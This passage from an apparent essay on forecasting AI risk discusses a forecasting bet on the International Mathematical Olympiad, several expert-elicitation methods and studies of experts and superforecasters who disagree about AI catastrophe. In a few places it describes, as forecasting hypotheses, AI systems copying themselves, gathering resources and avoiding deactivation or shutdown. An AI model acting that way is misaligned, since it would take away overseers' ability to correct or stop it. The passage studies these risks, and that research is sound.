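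The method takes more work than exchanging a list of questions because each person must learn to use concepts that may seem unnatural. Hickman and Agrawal tested their approach in a session at a 2023 forecasting conference, but participants proposed and judged crux questions without exchanging trees. The case for exchanging trees therefore rests on the reasoning behind it.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

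Finding a good crux can be hard even for people who know each other's views well. In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly, and tried to find a prediction they disagreed on. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the end of the world. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled in time.

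Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

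Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. If the chance of gold is 8%, a coherent forecaster who would rise from 25% to 40% after a gold would fall only to 23.7% without one. The bet's value of information (VOI) for the 2040 question is therefore about 0.007 bits, less than 1% of Christiano's uncertainty about that question.

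The bet also had little chance of bringing the two closer, because they differed by only 8 percentage points on the result. Even if gold would have moved Yudkowsky as much as it moved Christiano, their expected gap on the 2040 question could have shrunk by only about 1.3 points. Christiano recognised much of this at the time. He called the bet a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said it had little bearing on whether progress is continuous or how far to trust trends.

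In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. Willison (2025) reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that each scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won the bet. The Manifold page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* shows that the prediction market on the bet closed on 9 December, and a comment on Christiano's post says that Christiano confirmed the result. The sixth problem was also the hardest under the rule Christiano had set in advance, so his more confident prediction held up that year.

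This bet was carefully specified but still ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before that summer's contest. Before the contest, Christiano commented on the same market that if Yudkowsky claimed victory for a later attempt, then "we just weren't predicting the same event". Christiano would have given that version about 10%. Both companies succeeded in July, so the ambiguity did not affect the outcome.

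Yudkowsky had given the gold medal result twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or one bit. If no AI had won gold, that person should have favoured Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano thought it would be reasonable to update less than these ratios imply, because neither of them had studied the question carefully. Both had also considered a gold medal unlikely, and a forecaster who had said 50% would have beaten them easily.

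Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal added little to the evidence about AI progress available in mid-2025. By bad luck, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. People had learned much more since early 2022, but mostly before the contest. For example, a Google system had already reached silver-medal standard in 2024. In his comment on the market, Christiano said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

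The yes-or-no result also left out how AI won. Christiano's 8% was mostly for the chance that a traditional theorem-proving program would win on an easy set of problems, and he had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics. The winning systems were language models, and OpenAI's wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools, according to the company's announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. The problem they failed to solve was a hard one in combinatorics. A bet on the type of system and the type of problem would have tested Christiano's reasoning more directly. One reader of the original post commented that, by the time the result came in, they had lost track of the models of the world that had produced the disagreement.

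## Methods for eliciting judgments one link at a time

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on the terms of their bet in conversation and still described slightly different events. Elicitation protocols reduce this risk by fixing the question, the order in which people answer and discuss it, and what happens to the answers afterwards. For a scenario, the organisers ask about one link at a time and tell the experts to assume that the earlier links have held. Protocols differ most in how they treat disagreement that remains after discussion. Some preserve it, some average the answers, and some have the group settle on a single answer.

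### Delphi

In a Delphi study, experts answer alone and usually write down their reasons. An organiser removes the names and shows everyone the answers. The experts then answer again, for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior expert can contradict a famous one, who can then back down without embarrassment. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method to a 1963 paper by Dalkey and Helmer.

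Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in 1999. Delphi panels were more accurate than a plain average of separate individuals' judgments in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. In many of these experiments, students answered general-knowledge questions, so the results are weak evidence about experts judging unprecedented events.

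Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a three-round Delphi in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. They argue that the rounds reduce artificial disagreement, which comes from misunderstood definitions or hasty reasoning, and leave genuine disagreement. The experts' written reasons also revealed a fault in the survey, which made them rate the risk to the welfare of AI systems by adapting a scale that measured harm to people. Several explained that their ratings of this risk reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a view of the risk.

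Assuming no extra precautions, the panel gave dangerous AI capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different routes to that threshold. An expert who feared an expensive cyberattack and one who feared an engineered pandemic could both have written 20%. Further rounds would not have revealed the difference unless one of them explained their route, but questions about individual links would have. The interval around the average, 17% to 26%, measures uncertainty in the panel's mean, not how far apart its members were.

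### IDEA and the second estimate

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert studies the question and gives a first estimate, discusses the answers and reasons with the others, and then gives a second estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. The discussion is for clearing up ambiguous wording and sharing evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

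In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) applied IDEA to one link in a cyberattack on a large company. They asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating malware, given that the earlier steps have worked. The researchers told the experts that this chance was 25% without AI, then showed them a hacking puzzle and asked what the chance would be if that was the hardest puzzle the group's AI could solve.

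Experts made estimates for five puzzles, which the fastest human teams had solved in times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise. They held their discussions in two separate groups.

| Fastest human solution | First estimates, everyone | Second estimates, group A | Second estimates, group B |
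|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 25–75% | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 25–55% | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 30–50% | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 32–60% | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 37–75% | 70–75% | 38% |

On the easiest puzzle, one expert started at 75% while the other six were between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, this expert was at 30%. The published data don't include a reason for the change, but a drop of 45 points in a few minutes looks more like the correction of a misread question than a change of mind. Murray and colleagues also excluded two experts completely after later conversations confirmed that they had misinterpreted the question.

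The two groups still disagreed on the hardest puzzle at the end. The three experts in group A gave final estimates between 70% and 75%, while the two remaining in group B both gave 38%. If every other link stayed the same, replacing group B's average with group A's would nearly double the probability of the whole attack.

Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that the puzzles are isolated challenges, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use an AI well. The crux is whether success at puzzles predicts success in real operations. Testing AIs on more puzzles would not settle this, so Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI improves people's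 performance.

Discussion may also have created some of the gap. On the easiest puzzle, the two groups' final averages were within about a point of each other. On the fourth, one member of group A moved from 40% to 55% after seeing colleagues at 55% and 60%, and the gap between the group averages grew from 18 points to 25. This expert may have learned something or may have conformed. Because the groups never heard each other's arguments, the second estimates cannot show whether the gap would have remained after a joint discussion. A third round with mixed groups would have tested that.

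The five final answers for the hardest puzzle average 58%, although nobody answered between 38% and 70%. The experts split into two groups, each fairly confident of a different conclusion, but someone who saw only the average could easily think they were moderately unsure.

### Agreeing on one distribution

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a group of experts works toward a single probability distribution for a quantity. Each expert first privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, the median, and usually the lower and upper quartiles. A facilitator plots everyone's answers as curves and leads a discussion of why they differ. The group then chooses one curve to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. Because the curve describes the observer's beliefs, experts can accept it without giving up their own.

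The experts' private curves show where they disagree. Like the ranges in flags, the curves help distinguish guesses from substantive differences. To choose the observer's curve, the experts must then say how much weight each piece of evidence deserves.

The agreed curve can hide these differences. If the five malware experts had used SHELF, they might have settled on a broad curve centred near 55% and stretching from 35% to 75%. Five people with no idea of the answer could have produced the same curve. The experts would need a study of whether puzzles predict real operations, while almost any evidence would help the uninformed group. Organisers should therefore publish the private curves beside the agreed one.

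### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organisers already know. For each test question, an expert gives a low, middle and high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, above the high value 5% of the time, and in each of the two ranges between them 45% of the time.

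With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in those four intervals. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might have 5 in each. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which is about 0.0001 for this overconfident expert. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't earn a high weight by giving ranges wide enough to contain anything. The organisers multiply the two scores to get an expert's weight and can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

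In 2017, Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke tested the method on 33 studies, using some test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. The weighted combination beat a plain average in 26 studies on a measure that combines calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, because the plain average was better calibrated on the questions used for checking.

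Test questions can reveal that a disagreement comes partly from overconfidence. If forecaster B rules out A's number but B's ranges often missed the true answers to the test questions, B has less reason to rule it out. The method can also hide a disagreement, because an expert given zero weight has no effect on the result, even if only that expert noticed a missing link. For AI scenarios, the harder problem is finding suitable questions. Organisers could ask about last year's benchmark scores or spending on data centres, but people who know those figures may be no better at judging what superintelligent systems would do.

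### Every step of a cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies IDEA to a full risk model built by the research group SaferAI. The scenario is a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock up the victim's data and demand payment. The model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It splits each attempt into stages, such as getting into the network and moving through it, and experts estimate the probability that each stage succeeds, assuming the previous one did.

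SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Covering all ten factors at five levels of AI ability would require 50 judgments from each expert. Each judgment included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, a confidence level and a reason. The experts gave their judgments twice, with an online discussion led by superforecasters in between. To save time, SaferAI did not ask about stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. This omission probably made little difference, since raising a stage's success rate from 85% to 100% increases the final result by less than a fifth.

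The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the probabilities of the stages. As the AI's assumed ability rose, their estimates of quantities spread further apart, while the spread of their probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Still, a forecaster who writes a scenario only as a chain of probabilities could miss the largest differences in expected harm.

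SaferAI also compared the width of each expert's range with the distance between that expert's best guess and the group average. One might expect experts who know they are outliers to give wider ranges. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A wide range therefore seems to mean different things from different people, which makes it harder to use ranges to tell guesses from supported judgments. Some answers also looked like plain mistakes. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value without AI, apparently overlooking that baseline.

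When SaferAI combined the answers, each run of its simulation used only one expert's numbers. This avoids creating a composite forecaster, which is what happened when separate medians were taken of the superforecasters' answers for each of Carlsmith's premises. It also preserves the connections between each expert's judgments, since an expert who expects AI to help with one stage may expect it to help with the others for the same reason.

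Models of biological attacks depend even more on elicitation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that cyber experts can consult decades of incident data, while biological risk has little history and most scenarios are hypothetical. It calls for panels that include specialists in biological weapons, people who work in biodefence, and people who can estimate how much real-world help a model's test scores imply. Each group may be best placed to judge different links, so averaging the whole panel's answers on every link could give too much weight to people answering outside their field.

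### Conditional trees

These protocols start from a preset list of links. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, experts on catastrophic AI risk often contest the structure of a scenario as well as its numbers. A method that lets them propose the links can reveal disagreements about structure.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method, developed by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. They then named earlier events that would change this number substantially. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that a previous event in the tree had happened. By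 default, the interviewer looked for warning signs at three successive dates, and these signs formed one path to extinction. Interviewees were promised $1,000 for producing one of the most valuable questions, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. For example, a "warning shot" in which AI takes away people's administrative power would count as having happened if, by 2030, AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or froze the assets of 1% of the population for more than a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how the answer would change their estimate of the probability of extinction.

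The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting platforms. They scored each question by its value of information (VOI) for the extinction question, as a percentage of the maximum. The table lists the top five from each source.

| Question from the interviews | Score | Question from the platforms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success of a major alignment effort | 0.28% |
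| Administrative warning shot | 3.55% | A long-running bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| AI seeks power and developers must try to disable it | 1.59% | Machine intelligence on a par with humans | 0.14% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference. For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few questions and forecasters that the difference could have been due to chance.

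The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because platforms do not select popular questions for what they reveal about extinction. People often forecast those questions because the events matter in themselves. The scores also depend on superforecasters' predictions of how much they would change their own minds, and they spent no more than a minute on each question. Nobody yet knows whether their views would shift as much as they predicted, though FRI could check when the first questions resolve in 2030. In the meantime, the public can use a series on the forecasting platform Metaculus to forecast extinction, four of the most informative indicators, and extinction given each of those indicators.

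The two camps seemed to look for different evidence. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether AI systems had been aligned. McCaslin and colleagues treat this as weak evidence. Most of the experts were very worried about AI and the superforecasters were sceptical, so the difference could come from their views on risk, their training or their skill at forecasting. If the difference is real, an alignment success that reassured the experts would not change many sceptics' views, and the two sides would need to agree in advance on other evidence.

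Conditional trees are expensive to build. McCaslin and colleagues suggest turning only one or two ideas per interview into full questions in future.

### Cross-impact balance

A conditional tree follows events towards one outcome. Cross-impact balance suits a scenario in which several developments influence one another, and it identifies which combinations of developments are consistent with one another. Experts choose a few factors and a few possible states for each. They then rate how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3.

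The calculation tests one combination at a time. For every possible state l of a factor j, it adds up the influence from the current states of all the other factors:

score(j, l) = Σ C(i → j, l), summed over every factor i other than j,

where C is the experts' rating for the state that factor i is in. A combination is consistent if every factor is already in its highest-scoring state, with ties allowed.

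Here is an invented example with three factors. Relations between the leading countries are either rivalrous or cooperative, rules on AI are loose or strict, and AI progress is fast or slow. Each number shows how much the state on the left promotes the state at the top. The opposite state gets the same number with the sign reversed.

| | Rivalry | Loose rules | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rivalry** | – | +2 | +1 |
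| **Cooperation** | – | −2 | −1 |
| **Loose rules** | 0 | – | +2 |
| **Strict rules** | 0 | – | −2 |
| **Fast progress** | +2 | −1 | – |
| **Slow progress** | −1 | +1 | – |

In the combination of rivalry, loose rules and fast progress, rivalry scores 0 + 2 = 2, loose rules score 2 − 1 = 1, and fast progress scores 1 + 2 = 3. All three scores are positive, so the combination is consistent. If the rules were strict instead, rivalry and fast progress would still give loose rules a score of 1, and the strict rules would be under pressure to change. Of the eight combinations, the only consistent ones are rivalry with loose rules and fast progress, and cooperation with strict rules and slow progress.

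Suppose a second expert accepts every rating except one. This expert thinks fast progress would frighten governments into working together, and so changes the rating for its effect on rivalry from +2 to −2. The first combination is no longer consistent, and only the cooperative one remains. The two experts might have described their views as optimism and pessimism about AI, but they disagree about only one rating. Repeating the calculation with one rating changed at a time shows which disputes affect the result.

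The method doesn't give probabilities, and a consistent combination may still be unlikely. It also requires many ratings. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to supply them for a study of Germany's energy transition to 2050. The study had 15 factors with three states each, which meant 1,890 ratings and more than 14 million possible combinations. The model played five experts in fields such as policy, technology and public behaviour. The simulated experts argued about each item, recorded dissent and then had to reach a consensus.

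The simulated panel also gave each rating a confidence level from 1 to 5. A computer ran the model 10,000 times, varying low-confidence ratings more than high-confidence ones, so here the flags on the assumptions affected the range of futures. Ross and Ross kept the full discussions, more than 250,000 words, so a critic can look up the argument behind any rating. They caution that a consistent combination can still make an incoherent story.

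Agreement among five characters played by one model is weak evidence because the characters are not independent experts. SaferAI also used a language model to simulate experts on its ransomware scenario, and found that the simulated experts differed from one another less than the human experts did. Human experts could use the model's ratings as a first draft and concentrate on the ones they reject.

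The think tank CFG used less arithmetic to choose its AI scenarios. It defined nine yes-or-no conditions, which give 512 combinations, and used its own judgment to rule out pairs and triplets of conditions that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it removed every future in which the United States and China escalate an AI race without automated AI research, reasoning that AI would probably not become such a high national priority without the rapid gains automation brings. A reader who thinks prestige or military uses alone could drive a race can see which assumption to dispute. CFG also left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these futures plausible but less important to policymakers than ones with misuse, so readers can't assume that CFG thought every missing scenario was unlikely.

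### Separating the story from the price

*Dark Speculation*, a 2025 proposal for analysing extreme AI risks, divides the work between two groups. The first writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including their causes and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results.

Because the writers do not set the probabilities, their growing confidence in their own stories matters less. Separating the two tasks also helps locate disagreements. Two underwriters who price the same story differently disagree about its likelihood or its cost. If two analysts use the same prices but reach different totals, they must have started from different sets of stories. However, a vivid, detailed story may still seem more likely to the underwriters than a plain one, an effect that Tversky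 and Kahneman found.

### Forecasts published without reasons

Most of these methods collect reasons along with the numbers, but many published forecasts give only the final probability and perhaps a list of themes. Some forecasters consider this a serious waste. A good forecaster often builds a small model of the problem that others could inspect, correct and use on the next question. Tournaments give little incentive to publish one because they score forecasts only on accuracy. Organisers also need dozens of questions to tell skill from luck, so competitors usually gain more from getting every answer roughly right than from studying one question in depth.

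Defenders of plain numbers reply that reasons take a long time to write, and that a source with a good record is useful without them. Few people check the physics behind a weather forecast. Readers can also use numbers to see where opinion has shifted or two people disagree, and so where to ask for reasons. Some of the demand for explanations may come from distrust of the forecasters, which a fluent rationale written by an AI would do little to reduce. Others object that explaining a subject in depth is research, and that calling it forecasting is confusing.

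The comparison with weather is weak for long-range AI scenarios, because nobody has a long record of forecasting them. Reasons also affect how to combine forecasts, because nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether forecasters relied on the same evidence. Suppose three people start from even odds and each arrive at 70%. If they relied on the same report, the combined forecast should stay near 70%. If each had independent evidence, it should be about 93%.

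Experts may not give reasons for their estimates, even in a study designed to collect them. In the malware workshop, one group B member's estimates rose from 25.5% on the easiest puzzle to 38% on the hardest, but the published data contain no written reason for any of them.

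## What happened when opposed forecasters examined their disagreement

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which developed the conditional trees, rewarded forecasters for improving other people's forecasts, to get them to write down their reasons. The following year, it brought together a smaller group of people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them look for their cruxes. Enough time has passed to check some of the near-term forecasts.

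### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The tournament rewarded accurate predictions and written reasons that made other participants' predictions more accurate. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks.

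Ordinary forecasting contests are good at tracking the chances of short-run events. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that tracking them helps against a distant disaster only if they are precursors to it, so a new kind of contest should also reward people for finding early-warning indicators.

For each danger, participants estimated the chance of human extinction and the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as FRI's Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. For AI by 2100, the median AI expert gave extinction a 3% chance and catastrophe 12%, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear and biological risks, but the difference was much larger for AI.

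Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran the follow-up study, say that neither group persuaded the other much over four months of discussion, and that the two often agreed about near-term AI but still disagreed about extinction.

Two critics suggested explanations for the results. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too short when they had a dozen other questions to discuss. Peter McCluskey, who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, a longer discussion between better-informed people should have brought the two sides closer.

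### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, FRI tested this with an adversarial collaboration between 22 people. The 11 sceptics had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and their reasoning had impressed FRI or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers, or generalist researchers who knew AI well, whom FRI expected to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. FRI looked for them first through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then more widely.

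The forecasters' ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that left the world with fewer than a million people or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

Participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and proposed cruxes. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, of which 33 got a ten-minute forecast and four got an hour's work.

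The table shows their estimates for the ultimate question.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Range | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The odds implied by the concerned median were about 330 times those implied by the sceptical median at the start, and about 210 times at the end.

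Even this movement may have had little to do with the conversations. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators had begun to pay attention. Only one of the six cited something resembling an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. FRI had no comparison group that followed the same news without talking to opponents, so it cannot tell how much the discussions contributed.

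FRI checked whether the sceptics had given low numbers only because they thought a few people in remote places would survive almost anything. It asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant gave 32% and the median sceptic 1%, a smaller gap than for existential catastrophe but still a very large one.

Rosenberg and colleagues then considered four explanations: poor understanding of the other side's arguments, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the longer run, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

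### Did they understand each other?

In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. For their own side, the sceptics wrote that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. Concerned participants listed much the same arguments for the sceptics. The sceptics could explain why aligning AI may be a hard technical problem and why competition might make companies careless. They also understood instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being shut down.

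Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the first explanation. They concede that a deeper understanding may take longer to reach, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

The sceptics' version of the concerned case left out a claim that seems important, that *survival* would require many things to go right. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study pointed out that the concerned group's own list began with this claim. It reverses the burden of proof in the debate, and someone who had missed it would find the rest of the concerned case much weaker. Only one of the survey answers in the report includes the claim, so its absence from the sceptics' version could be an accident of a short survey, though at least two other concerned participants made the same point elsewhere in the project.

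### Would events by 2030 settle it?

The two groups expected different things in the near term, but most of those differences had little bearing on catastrophe. The table gives group medians for four of the questions. Since FRI took each median separately, a row may not match any one person's answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
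|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Evaluator finds dangerous capabilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |

The groups' forecasts on mandatory testing differed by 70 points, but learning the answer would not have changed the median estimate of catastrophe in either group. A theoretical solution to alignment would remove almost all of the concerned group's worry but would not change the median sceptic's estimate.

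The last question in the table was the best convergent crux, meaning a question whose answer should bring people's views closer together. The question is whether METR or a similar evaluator will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". It was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

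Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the median pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance, and Yael gives it 31.5%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the evaluator finds the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

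They combine the pair's two probabilities for the finding into a single probability of 22%, and report that the expected gap falls from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The 5% comes from the logarithmic measure behind VOD. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives 21.7 points, a narrowing of about 1.0 point rather than 1.2.

Blake's forecast would hardly change whether or not the evaluator found the capabilities. The two would converge if years went by without the finding, because Yael would grow less worried. If the evaluator did find the capabilities, their forecasts would be further apart than before. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, but gives the finding only a 1% chance.

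Concerned participants disagreed among themselves about whether the finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others thought it would show that evaluators were doing their job and could catch the problem in time, and that it might prompt governments to act. A few said they couldn't tell which of these opposing effects was stronger.

The same thing happened with a question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% in the sceptical group, and the two groups' answers did not overlap. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 said the risk would be higher, eight said lower and four saw no difference. Some reasoned that AI must be under control in an economy growing that fast.

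Some answers would move the groups' estimates further apart. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates, and one explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The groups trusted different people's reasoning, and each expected the people it trusted to change their minds only for good reasons, so participants would probably not just be following the crowd.

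No single question resolving by 2030 could have closed much of the gap, partly because of arithmetic. A coherent sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any news that would raise it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. FRI also looked for the events that would alarm the sceptics most, however unlikely. It found that even two separate incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 1.3%. There may also be better cruxes that nobody in the project thought of.

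### A thousand years instead of eighty

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, though people often assume this is the main dispute. Powerful AI was defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic put the probability at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%.

They disagreed about what would follow. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen.

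Sceptics expected a long wait because they thought some important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. They also thought AI would need physical abilities to gain power over physical resources, and that robotics would take longer to develop than reasoning. They saw some chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or because they chose not to. The median sceptic put the probability of this at about 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

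The two groups also disagreed about whether capable AI would have dangerous goals. The sceptics thought that an AI could have many different goals, that wiping out humanity would serve few of them, and that violence is risky and takes a lot of resources. Blake compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their kitchens but don't try to hunt down everywhere on Earth. The concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need to want people dead to kill them. It might see them as a threat to its control of resources, or use up what they need to live while pursuing something else, much as humans have reshaped most of the planet's surface with little regard for other mammals.

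At a participant's suggestion, FRI also surveyed everyone about a broader set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years. These were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
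| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' medians don't add up to 100% because each was taken separately. Going by the last row, the concerned group puts the chance of a bad outcome over the whole period at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less when they consider a longer period and more kinds of harm.

The groups may agree less than these totals suggest, because they were worried about different disasters. The median forecast that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among sceptics. Sceptics put the chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by then at 4%, twice the concerned group's figure. If the same pattern holds in later centuries, the two totals are made up of different events, and people who agree on them could still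 want very different precautions. There is also little reason to trust anyone's forecasts for the year 3023.

### Which claim is extraordinary?

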